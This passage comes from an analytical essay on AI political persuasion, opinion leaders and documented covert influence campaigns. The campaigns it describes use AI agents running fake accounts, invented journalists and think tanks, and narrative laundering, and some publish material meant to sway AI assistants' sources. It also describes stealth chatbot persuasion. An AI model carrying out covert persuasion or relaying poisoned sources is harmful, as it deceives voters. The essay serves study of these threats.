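which matches the observed effect apart from rounding. If they had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average would have been about 0.18. Rarity therefore accounts for a factor of about two and weak persuasion for a factor of about five. The hints in a conversation ran to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 words in the open chat, and some of their effect had probably faded by the final survey.

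After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen the topic come up, so the researchers added an economics story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. Elections come up even less often. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, six weeks before the midterms. About 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation.

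A campaign without its own chatbot has to invite people to talk. Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar to anyone who had a conversation with it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 wrote at least two messages, or 0.9 percent. If those people moved as far as the participants in the 2026 experiments, the average shift among everyone who saw the ad would be

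12.9 points × 0.0088 ≈ 0.11 points,

and several months later it would be about 0.02 points. Even these figures may be too high, because Chen and colleagues found that survey participants engaged more readily with the chatbot than people who came through the ads.

Opinion leaders can ignore an ad too, so low engagement reduces δ as well as ε. It affects the second step much less, because once a leader has changed her mind, her friends hear about it without clicking on anything. Lazarsfeld's team saw this advantage of conversation in 1940. The experiments measure persuasion among people who are already listening, so they leave out the main thing leaders were supposed to contribute, which was reaching people who aren't.

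### What does a persuaded voter cost?

Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost of persuading one voter. They first spent $199.74 on ads that offered no payment and got 55 conversations, at $3.63 each plus 5 cents to run the model. In their survey experiment, support for the policy was still about 5 percentage points higher after five weeks, so they assumed that one conversation in twenty wins a vote. That gives $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74 per persuaded voter. Offering a dollar brought the cost down to $53, and recruiting through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, brought it down to $48. They estimated that conventional video advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter.

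The comparison with advertising is shaky. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14 percent, but they used the lowest, 1 percent. With the median, an ad costs about $7 per persuaded voter instead of $100. They applied no such discount to the chatbot. The later finding that newer models are more persuasive than campaign videos would lower the chatbot's cost by a factor of about two, which isn't enough to match the ad's $7.

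The breakdown of the cost is more reliable than the total. AI accounted for 5 cents of the $3.68 and the rest bought attention, so even free AI would barely have made these conversations cheaper. The earlier example, in which AI cut the cost of an ordinary contact from $1 to 10 cents, doesn't fit a campaign that has to advertise for its audience. It is more realistic for a company whose chatbot people already use.

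Direct persuasion is also hard to scale. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the paid ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. That many votes could decide a close election, but it is a small effect for an ad shown to half the adults in the country.

### One step instead of two

Bennett and Manheim argued in *The One-Step Flow of Communication* (2006) that public communication in the United States was moving away from the two-step flow because campaigns could now target individuals directly. They attributed the change partly to technology and partly to a new relationship between individuals and society. Bennett and Iyengar (2008) described an earlier society in which people commonly belonged to parties, churches, unions and service organisations, and made sense of media messages together. People who belong to no such group may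 have no opinion leader between them and a campaign's messages.

Chatbots, which have more than a billion users, look like an extreme case of the one-step flow, since each person gets a private answer to their own question. They fit Bennett and Manheim's thesis less well in two respects. The thesis stresses refined targeting, which added very little in the 2025 experiments. It also describes campaigns deciding who receives which message, whereas chatbot users usually choose the subject themselves and seldom choose politics.

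There is also some reason to think the second step hasn't disappeared. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which people were more willing to share an argument against their own position if they believed an AI had written it. Willingness reported in a survey is weak evidence of what people do, but it suggests that someone persuaded by a chatbot might pass the argument on to others.

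### Is the chatbot an opinion leader?

One can also object that a widely trusted chatbot is itself an opinion leader. It interprets news and other sources and passes them on to people who ask, so information still travels in two steps. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) models AI agents that relay messages in a similar way, each weighing the position it receives against the one its own evidence supports.

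The objection has some force. People now ask chatbots for advice on all sorts of things, as women in Decatur asked opinion leaders. Lu and Tormala's participants also saw AI as well informed, less biased than a person and less intent on persuading them. Friends in Erie County also had the advantage of seeming less intent on persuading.

But a chatbot isn't part of anyone's social circle, so it fits the original definition of an opinion leader no better than a newspaper does. It may also lose people's trust easily. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that models persuade less when people see them as politically biased. In the field experiment, people who used the stealth chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, even though its hints were brief.

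In the network models, a chatbot's influence depends more on its position in the network than on what we call it. A chatbot that everyone consults resembles the single leader in Golub and Jackson's example. Suppose it always argues for 100, everyone else starts at 50 and stubbornness is 0.3. If each person gives it 1 percent of their attention, average opinion settles at 51.1. At 5 percent, it settles at 55.2. Nobody has measured the real percentage, but political conversations with chatbots are rare, which suggests that it is low for now.

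Changing what such a chatbot tells people would be both seeding and broadcasting, because one change reaches every user. The company that runs the chatbot can do this most easily, but outsiders might manage it indirectly by influencing the sources it draws on. Velez and colleagues describe this indirect route as a growing concern and think it could have larger effects than their own intervention. They also note that independent auditors could detect a change by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers.

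## Does a trusted messenger strengthen AI-written persuasion?

Chatbots persuade people who talk to them, but few people accept an invitation to discuss politics with one. An opinion leader already has her followers' attention and, presumably, their trust. For that trust to help a campaign, she has to accept the AI-written message and pass it on, enough of it has to remain when she retells it, and her followers have to respond more strongly to her than they would to the same words from a stranger. The averaging models leave out most of these steps, because people in them take in their contacts' exact opinions every round.

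### Multiplying the four links

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a message moves ordinary people by 10 points when it reaches them directly. It moves a leader half as far. She brings it up with 40 percent of her followers, half of its force survives her retelling, and followers respond twice as strongly to her as to a stranger. The average follower then moves by

10 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 2 = 2 points.

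If an opinion leader has five followers, contacting her produces 5 points of change in her and a total of 10 in her followers. Contacting a random person who tells nobody produces 10 points, so contacting the leader has 1.5 times the effect. The table shows results under different assumptions, and all of its numbers are invented.

| Case | Leader's shift, relative to others | Followers she tells | Force that survives | Response to her, relative to a stranger | Average follower's shift, in points | Random contacts she is worth |
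|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 1 | 80% | 80% | 2 | 12.8 | 7.4 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 40% | 50% | 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Poor | 0.5 | 20% | 30% | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Leader paid to post the AI's text | payment instead | 40% | 100% | 1.2 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

In the middle case, losses leave a tenth of the message's effect before trust is taken into account. For the second-hand message to match the original, followers would have to respond ten times as strongly to the leader as they would to a stranger.

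That comparison assumes that people read messages sent to them directly. Chen and colleagues' chatbot ad would have moved the average person who saw it by about 0.1 points. Two points per follower is nearly twenty times that, though somebody still has to get the leader to engage with the message.

### Are leaders easier or harder to move?

Opinion leaders tend to follow politics more closely than other people, which probably makes them harder to persuade. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube during the 2024 election campaign. The creators seemed to have the largest effect on people who started out more conservative and had been getting less political information. The study was too small to measure these differences precisely, and the participants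 were followers rather than leaders. Still, the pattern is consistent with the idea that each new argument matters less to someone who has already heard many.

The political scientist John Zaller proposed in 1992 that attentive people come across more political messages but also have more reasons to reject the ones they disagree with. Suppose 90 percent of very attentive people notice a message and a tenth of those accept it, while half of moderately attentive people notice it and 40 percent of those accept it. A broadcast then wins over 9 percent of the very attentive and 20 percent of the moderately attentive. If a campaign makes sure that everyone it contacts notices the message, the figures rise to 10 and 40 percent. So a campaign that delivers its message personally gains little from an opinion leader's attentiveness and still faces her resistance.

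A campaign can avoid the problem of changing leaders' minds by choosing leaders who already agree with it and paying them. Of the 40 political and mostly apolitical creators in the experiment, 26 had fellowships from the Better Internet Initiative, which educates audiences about policy issues such as climate change and health care. The initiative selected fellows largely for their reach, rapport with their audience and compatibility with its values. It paid them below-market rates to make around ten fact-checked videos over a year, on issues they chose and in their own voice.

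Only a small part of what the creators said was paid for, though. The mostly apolitical creators, all of them fellows, each posted about 118 videos during the study, and about 23 of those touched on politics. Political activists who already agree with a campaign often have followers who agree with it too. A campaign might prefer creators who usually talk about food or fashion, partly because they may reach a more mixed audience.

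### Will she pass it on?

An opinion leader can change her mind without telling anyone, and speaking up may alienate her followers. Chmel and colleagues cite a study by Kim and York (2025) of Instagram influencers who suddenly became political after the outbreak of the Israel–Hamas conflict. Their loyal followers, whom the researchers identified as long-time frequent commenters, disengaged. Someone who earns a living from her audience therefore has a good reason to stay silent or to ask for a lot of money to speak up.

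The neighbourhood opinion leader has less to lose, but her friends may not want to hear about politics from her. Political scientist Taylor Carlson's *Learning about politics from others gives you less information* (2019) mentions work with Jaime Settle suggesting that people avoid discussing politics with someone who knows more than they do because it makes them uncomfortable. The villagers in Odisha who were embarrassed to ask about the new currency rules behaved similarly. If this is common, the best-informed people may have fewer chances to pass a message on than their knowledge would suggest.

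A lot of political information passes from person to person. In 2014, about 65 percent of Americans said they learned about politics by word of mouth, and Carlson estimates that about a third learn mainly from their peers, in conversation or on social media.

Knowing that AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make people less willing to share it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans how likely they were to share a policy message. Their answers didn't differ significantly whether they thought an AI model had written it, thought a policy expert had, or weren't told who wrote it. The experiment measured stated intentions, not actual sharing, and the messages concerned issues such as pay for college athletes, on which sharing carries little social risk.

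### What survives retelling?

In *Through the Grapevine*, Carlson (2019) tested retelling with a version of the game of telephone. Participants read a Reuters article about the US economy in the first quarter of 2017 and wrote a message telling someone else about it. Carlson then had each person in a nationally representative sample read either the article or one of these messages and take a quiz.

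The messages were much shorter and less precise than the article. They were also slanted, with Republicans describing the economy during Donald Trump's first months as president more positively than Democrats did. People who read a message learned significantly less than people who read the article. The article made its readers think the economy was doing worse, but the messages didn't change their readers' views.

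People learned as much from a message as from the article only if its writer knew more about politics than they did and belonged to the same party. This is encouraging for seeding, because an opinion leader may well meet both conditions. But even these readers judged the economy differently from people who had read the article. Carlson also warns that people tend to overestimate how much their peers know, which makes such informants hard to find.

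*No Need to Watch* (Druckman, Levendusky and McLain, 2017) describes an experiment in which some participants watched partisan media and then discussed it with others who hadn't. Here, by contrast, the discussions shifted the opinions of people who hadn't watched, and could even amplify the programme's effect. The effect depended on who was in the group, particularly whether its members all supported the same party. This is some of the clearest experimental evidence for a second step in political persuasion, although the researchers say it is unclear how often it happens outside the laboratory.

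Differences between the two experiments could explain the results. Carlson's participants read one written message from a stranger about a dull economic report, and they couldn't ask questions. Druckman's team used partisan material and live discussion. A listener can forget every figure in a partisan argument and still remember which side it supported. In a later book, also called *Through the Grapevine*, Carlson finds that political information becomes sparser, more biased and less accurate as it passes from person to person, but also more mobilizing.

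AI-written persuasion may lose more of its force than most messages do when people retell it, because much of that force seems to come from the number of claims it makes. An opinion leader might tell her friends only that she has changed her mind and give one reason. They would then be responding much more to her judgement than to the AI's argument, so the quality of the AI's writing would matter mainly for persuading her.

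An influencer on social media can copy or repost the AI's text in full, which makes her a better carrier of detailed arguments than a neighbour. But copying or reposting may also make the message less personal. In the Indonesian vaccination experiment, much of the benefit of a celebrity's name came from the celebrity appearing to be the author.

### How much does the messenger add?

The experiment by Chmel and colleagues comes closest to testing trusted messengers in a real election. They recruited 4,716 people and recommended five creators to some of them, matched to each person's interests. These creators were mostly political, mostly apolitical with occasional progressive content, or entirely non-political. Some participants could earn $20 every two weeks by answering questions about the creators' non-political content. The main results come from the group offered this payment, who watched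 roughly 60 videos each between August and December. Another group received no recommendations but got texts and emails every two weeks summarising the progressive messages that the fellowship promoted.

The researchers combined policy views, party ratings, vote choices and other measures into one index of how liberal each person's positions were. The table shows the shift in this index, in standard deviations, compared with people who received nothing.

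| | Just before the election | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Political creators | 0.080 | 0.099 |
| Mostly apolitical creators | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| Non-political creators | −0.071 | −0.008 |
| Texts and emails | 0.032 | 0.015 |

The political creators' effects are statistically significant at both times. The mostly apolitical creators' effect is borderline in January and indistinguishable from zero before the election. Their results look stronger when compared with the non-political group, which moved to the right before the election. Chmel and colleagues think it shifted because its members spent more time on social media when conservative content was doing well.

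Before the election, neither type of creator reliably outperformed the texts and emails, which are the important comparison for seeding. In January the political creators did, though the evidence is fairly weak. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trust, because 60 videos take far more of a person's attention than a short newsletter. Before the election, the political creators' effect was 2.5 times that of the texts, far less than ten times, and the extra content could account for all of the difference. The January ratio is larger but means little, because the texts' effect was so close to zero.

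The comparison between creators provides better evidence that trust strengthens persuasion. On a five-point scale, participants rated the mostly apolitical creators 0.24 points more trustworthy than the political ones before the election, and 0.29 points more in January. About 20 percent of the mostly apolitical creators' videos were political, compared with 77 percent for the political creators. Chmel and colleagues calculate that, per political video, the mostly apolitical creators changed views of the parties about three times as much as the political creators did. Their explanation is that a creator can influence people through either trust or volume.

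Diminishing returns could produce the same pattern. If the first ten political videos change someone's mind more than the next thirty, creators who make few of them will look more persuasive per video even if nobody trusts them more. Participants who trusted their creators more and felt more connected to them did shift further, but the researchers measured trust after participants watched the videos, and being persuaded may itself increase trust. When the researchers instead predicted trust from participants' earlier characteristics, the result was similar but less precise.

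In the experiment's strongest results, people who followed either political or mostly apolitical creators knew more about politics and became about 10 percentage points more likely to donate to liberal causes over conservative ones. The results on attitudes are less certain because, after correcting for the number of comparisons, Chmel and colleagues estimate that up to 30 percent of the significant ones could be false positives. Political creators raised reported voting for Kamala Harris by six points compared with non-political creators, but had no comparable effect in House or Senate races. None of the creators increased turnout or protest, and the study didn't measure whether followers persuaded anyone else. Two of the researchers helped run the fellowship, though they had no access to the data. Chmel and colleagues also cite a month-long experiment on political influencers that found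 no change in college students' attitudes.

A credential by itself adds little. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, everyone assigned to a policy read the same AI-written text about it, and the texts moved people by 9.7 points on average. Saying that a policy expert wrote the text added about 1 point compared with naming no author, which isn't distinguishable from zero. That is a factor of about 1.1 in the multiplication above. *Media's New-Age Opinion Leaders* (Riley, 2025) surveyed only 115 people and measured perceptions rather than persuasion, but it also found that perceived expertise did little to explain whether someone saw an influencer as an opinion leader, whereas trustworthiness did.

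None of these experiments tested a messenger whom participants had known for many years, such as an old friend. Chmel and colleagues' participants had known their creators for a few months at most, and the researchers think people are likely to put more trust in creators they choose for themselves. So followers could respond to a long-standing leader much more strongly than these figures suggest. A tenfold difference would be surprising, but the evidence can't rule it out.

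### What if followers learn about the AI, or the money?

Labels saying that AI produced a message have had little effect on persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that talking to a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with one. The estimates make it unlikely that the label reduced this effect by more than about 2 points. The label also made little difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. Nearly 98 percent of the people who saw the label remembered it afterwards.

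Gallegos and colleagues found much the same for written messages. People who thought AI had written the text changed their views by 1.0 point less than people who thought an expert had (95 percent interval from 2.9 less to 0.8 more), and by almost exactly as much as people who weren't told who wrote it. Older participants reacted more negatively to AI authorship than to human authorship. The researchers chose issues on which few people have firm views, so that any effect of the labels would be easier to detect.

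These results may not apply to a trusted leader. The messages in Gallegos and colleagues' study relied on evidence and logic, which a reader can assess without trusting the author. The researchers expect a larger penalty if AI writes more personal, human-sounding appeals. Opinion leaders normally talk this way. If a woman describes how a policy affected her family and her friends learn that AI wrote the story, they have reason to doubt that it happened. Earlier research cited in the study also found that people distrust headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines are true or a human wrote them.

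Learning that someone is trying to persuade them seems to affect people more than learning that the messenger is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduces its effect, while disclosing that it is an AI does not. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a small amount of education also helps. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) links political outreach in the US and UK to two penalties, one for trying to persuade people and one for using AI.

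Lazarsfeld's team thought friends were persuasive partly because they seemed to have no agenda. A payment reveals one, so followers would probably mind a leader's undisclosed payment more than her use of AI. In the invented case of the paid leader, suppose her followers discovered the payment and their response to her fell from 1.2 times to 0.5 times their response to a stranger. She would then be worth one random contact instead of 2.4, before counting the damage to anything she said later.

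The size of that effect is a guess, because Chmel and colleagues didn't vary whether viewers knew about the fellowship. Their results do show that people can trust a paid messenger. Participants rated the mostly apolitical creators the most trustworthy group, and all of those creators were receiving fellowship money. Working in their own voice and keeping politics to a small part of their output may have helped.

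### Can an AI persona earn trust?

An AI persona starts with no history and no real ties, but some evidence suggests it could do without them. Participants in Chmel and colleagues' study began with creators they hadn't been following, and within about ten weeks rated them almost 7 out of 10 on average. They said they felt very or extremely connected to around a quarter of these creators, although almost none of the creators can have known that a particular participant existed. Harff and colleagues attribute this kind of influence to personalised communication with followers, which an AI could provide by answering every comment.

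The well-informed informants in Carlson's experiment were strangers too. They only had to know more than the reader and support the same party, and an AI persona can appear to do both. Readers might not realize that the persona is AI. When Gallegos and colleagues gave no author for their AI-written messages, 39 percent of participants thought a human had written them, 31 percent thought AI had, and the rest were unsure.

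Getting noticed would be harder for a new persona. The creators in the experiment were real people on video, most with hundreds of thousands of followers, and the researchers both recommended them and paid participants to learn about them. The payments made people about 40 percentage points more likely to answer questions about the creators correctly. Without the quiz payments, the increase was only about 5 points. A new persona would have no existing audience and no research team recommending it, so it would need another way to hold people's attention for months.

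A persona might keep its followers' attention once they got used to it. After the payments stopped, participants whose YouTube histories the researchers could see still watched several of their creators' videos a week. The persona's operator could also introduce politics later, as the mostly apolitical creators did.

Being exposed as fake would probably hurt a persona more than being caught passing on AI-written text would hurt a human leader. A neighbour who shares such text still has a shared past with her friends. People who find out that a persona is fake also learn that its life story was invented and that somebody had a hidden purpose. The label experiments don't cover this, because participants learned about the AI before any relationship had formed. An operator could create a replacement in minutes, but the new persona would need months to earn trust.

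## Do real AI influence campaigns work through opinion leaders?

Like a new AI persona, the operators of a covert influence campaign start with an audience of strangers who have no reason to notice or believe them. Documented campaigns have dealt with this in three ways. Some flood platforms with fake accounts, which is close to a broadcast. Some invent an authority, such as a fake research institute or journalist. Others borrow the authority of real people who already have an audience, which is close to seeding.

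As far as investigators can tell, the campaigns that spread furthest got news outlets, influencers or politicians to repeat their material. Watts and Dodds would class most of this as media influence. In the best-documented cases, nobody seems to have tried to recruit opinion leaders in the Decatur sense, meaning people whose friends and neighbours ask them for advice.

### How far a campaign escapes its own accounts

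In 2020, Ben Nimmo, who now investigates influence operations for OpenAI, devised the Breakout Scale, the usual measure of a campaign's reach. It grades a campaign from 1 to 6 by how far its material spreads beyond the accounts its operators control. The examples are campaigns that OpenAI rated.

| Category | How far the material gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | False claims that someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data |
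| 2 | Several platforms without catching on, or several communities on one platform | An Iranian campaign's comments on the US–Iran war |
| 3 | Real audiences on several platforms | A self-described expert institute promoted from Russia |
| 4 | News media | Articles by the Iranian campaign's invented journalists |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | A Russian hoax about schools in Peru |
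| 6 | A policy change, other concrete action or a call for violence | None so far |

The scale measures who picked up a story, not how many people believed it, and it favours publicly visible routes. A campaign that won over a thousand neighbourhood opinion leaders might change many votes and still look like Category 1, because conversations at dinner leave no public trace. The same goes for a chatbot that persuades people in private.

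### Thousands of accounts, few readers

The most automated campaigns found so far relied on fake accounts. In the *New York Times* article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built AI agents from freely available Chinese models. Hundreds of agents opened networks of accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics. The campaigns were still crude, but unnamed US officials said they were among the first in which agents built on Chinese models handled every stage, from creating accounts to coordinating messages.

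IntelEye is a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. *NYT*, a Jerusalem Post article about the investigation, reports that IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but only about 1,000 of them worked. The agents posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections. A co-founder said their comments, meant to boost engagement, were not very successful. He also said the company was doing defensive research and doesn't run influence campaigns, so he had reason to play down the results.

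If only one account in ten works, each working account costs ten times its purchase price. Better writing doesn't change that.

Campaigns with more human involvement have had similar trouble. In June 2026, OpenAI exposed fake accounts that posed as Americans and joined the US debate over data centres. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI rated these campaigns 1 and 2, and that there is little evidence that anyone outside their own networks paid attention. OpenAI was not a neutral judge, since it wants to build data centres itself, but this interest gave it no obvious reason to understate the campaigns' reach.

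Even when a campaign's account has many followers, they may never have chosen to hear from the campaign. One X account in an operation that OpenAI put at the low end of Category 2 had 17,000 followers. Its creator set it up in 2014 and posted for three days, and it then stayed silent until mid-2024. OpenAI considers this pattern typical of accounts that someone has taken over.

Flooding is supposed to work by making a view look popular. In an interview published by Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy, the researcher Renée DiResta explains that fake likes and shares mislead people about how many others hold a position, and can crowd out real discussion. But this requires real people to see the accounts. Some posts by Spamouflage, a large Chinese network, received replies only from other fake accounts in the same network, according to Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI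 removes influence operations tied to Russia, China*. In the DeGroot model, accounts that get no attention from real people have no influence on them, no matter how many there are. Adding accounts may not help much even when people do see them, since four hostile accounts did not reliably move simulated agents further than one when exposure was equal.

### Inventing an authority

The International Burke Institute called itself an expert community and listed an address in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traced its promotion to ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. The institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favourably. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the supposed experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere on the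 internet. The site attributed one article, about migration, to an Australian professor of food science.

AI played a small part in the campaign. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the website, which typically got few views. The operation's Telegram channels did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category 3 because it was active on several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences. OpenAI considers the institution the operators built more significant than the audience it had reached so far, because they could expand the institution later.

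That worry is reasonable, but looking like an expert may not help much with ordinary readers. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, attributing an AI-written text to a policy expert made almost no difference. A fake institute could be more useful for getting past editors, who choose what a much larger audience reads.

An Iranian campaign, one of two described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), approached editors directly. The operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US–Iran conflict and write pitches. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that nearly 100 articles appeared at roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

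Not all of those articles needed an editor's approval. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that one of the invented journalists posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without prior review. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists.

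The same operators also posted batches of comments on social media, which got few likes, views or replies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2. This is unusually close to a comparison of the two methods, because one group used the same AI on the same conflict for both. But material in a real news outlet qualifies as Category 4 almost by definition, even if hardly anyone reads it. The published figures count articles and followers, but not readers or the work each method took.

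### A hoax that reached the European Parliament

The second campaign in OpenAI's October report was Russian and targeted Latin America. Its operators ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in the region. They controlled it through an invented persona, Mia Clark, and recruited local researchers who, OpenAI believes, didn't know they were working for a Russian group. Those researchers wrote much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors, but also to produce some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

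The campaign earned its Category 5 rating with a hoax that didn't need the research centre. The operators say they emailed schools in Lima in May 2026, posing as the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, and a Polish outlet then ran the story. In response, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera. The press coverage qualifies the campaign for Category 4, and the politician's response raises it to Category 5.

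The message passed through at least four hands, so this was a multi-step flow, but it didn't depend on personal trust. The school had to believe that an official email was genuine, the journalists had to find the event newsworthy, and the politician needed a reason to care about Bandera, which Polish history supplied. Nobody in the chain had to know the person before them or adopt a Russian view of the war. The DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models don't describe this process, because they assume that people move towards the opinions of those they trust.

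The operators' own reports are also poor evidence of success, because the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI warns against accepting their claims at face value. However, outside reporting supports parts of the Peruvian story, and some of the campaign's other false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

### Borrowing people who already have an audience

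The clearest example of seeding is Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that fabricates stories, often in staged or AI-generated videos. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview about the campaign with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University. The campaign first places an invented story online. Influencers then introduce it to communities that want to believe it, and real people repeat it without knowing where it came from. Researchers call this narrative laundering.

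Warren, Linvill and their colleagues studied 11 stories that accused Volodymyr Zelenskyy of corruption, each with an unusual detail. One claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery in New York. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, so the researchers could count posts on X that contained both words and compare them with all posts about Zelenskyy. On average, each story accounted for about 8 percent of posts about him in the week after it appeared.

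There was almost none of this talk before the story, so the story almost certainly caused it. But the keyword count includes people who mocked or debunked the story. It also doesn't show how much the influencers added. Measuring that would require comparing similar stories released with and without their help.

The influencers worked in receptive communities, as homophily would predict. That would be a serious weakness in a campaign to convert opponents, but Linvill thinks this one aims to change what people talk about. Politicians may mistake a noisy conversation for public opinion and respond to it, even if nobody has changed their mind. In that case, influence runs from the apparent crowd to the leader, the reverse of the second step in the two-step flow.

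One of the stories was that Zelenskyy's associates had bought him yachts. In December 2023 the BBC reported that US politicians had brought up yachts when arguing about aid to Ukraine. On that evidence the story would reach Category 5, although nobody can be sure that each politician got the idea from the campaign.

The Tenet Media case shows how expensive well-known messengers can be. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, with secretly channelling nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company. Reporters identified the company as Tenet, which published videos by popular conservative commentators. The commentators said they had been deceived, and the indictment describes a European investor whom the operators invented to hide the source of the money. The case is evidence about borrowing commentators' authority, not about AI persuasion, because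 people made the videos.

According to the indictment, the company posted nearly 2,000 videos and got more than 16 million views on YouTube. That is roughly 8,000 views per video, at a cost of about 60 cents per view if views on other platforms are excluded. By comparison, OpenAI counted about 255,000 YouTube views across 50 videos from a Russian campaign that used an AI newsreader, or about 5,100 per video. The famous commentators got only about 1.6 times as many YouTube views per video, a much smaller advantage than their fame would suggest. A view by a commentator's fan may matter much more than a view of an unknown newsreader, however, and neither figure shows how many viewers were real.

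Some operators try to encourage influencers without hiring them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes fake American and Chinese immigrant personas that encouraged an influencer's content criticising the United States. This could work if an influencer mistakes flattery for demand from her audience. It would cost much less than paying her a salary, and she would have no payment to disclose.

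Influence campaigns can also reach the audiences that chatbots already have. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video. A campaign can also write for chatbots deliberately. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes a fake American institute, invented by a marketing firm working for the Israeli government, that published more than 100 reports in little more than a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants.

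Velez and colleagues were concerned about this indirect route to chatbot users. For now, only a small share of conversations are about elections, which limits the damage. But people who ask about a candidate in the week before a vote may be unusually open to an answer.

### Is distribution the bottleneck?

When OpenAI published its first report on influence operations in May 2024, Nimmo argued that AI hadn't removed the operations' main obstacle. The five operations in the report had produced more content with fewer language errors, but they still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it". However much text operators generate, they fail if they can't get it to people in a way that seems credible.

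Later evidence mostly supports him. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a Russian-backed news site before and after its operators adopted AI. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the team examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that the site doubled its output while its articles stayed as persuasive as before. That would double the site's influence only if people also read twice as much of it.

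Graphics and videos have followed the same pattern as text. According to *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), the clear change has been in the speed and scale of production, although researchers had expected AI to make campaigns more sophisticated. In Chen and colleagues' trial with a legitimate chatbot, nearly all the money also went on getting people's attention.

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI had found by October 2026 that, of 30 operations, those that placed material in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This favours using an outlet's existing audience over flooding platforms with fake accounts, but it doesn't test seeding against a real broadcast, because ignored accounts don't reach everyone as a broadcast would. Flooding usually fails because few people receive the message, so its failure is weak evidence about ε, the models'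 term for the effect on a person who does.

Content and distribution are also harder to separate than Nimmo suggests. An editor who rejects clumsy English is part of the distribution system, and AI helped the Iranian operators get past several editors. Linvill told NPR that an operation like this would have struggled much more to write publishable English a few years ago. Fluent text that takes little effort to produce could therefore make distribution easier wherever someone judges a stranger by their writing, but it won't replace an influencer's existing audience or a neighbour's years of friendship.

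Even if a campaign solved distribution, people might still reject its message. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) concludes that generative AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but that whether such campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question. Operators have adopted the tools. Iranian state propagandists, for example, used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns.

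### Could AI swarms earn a place in a community?

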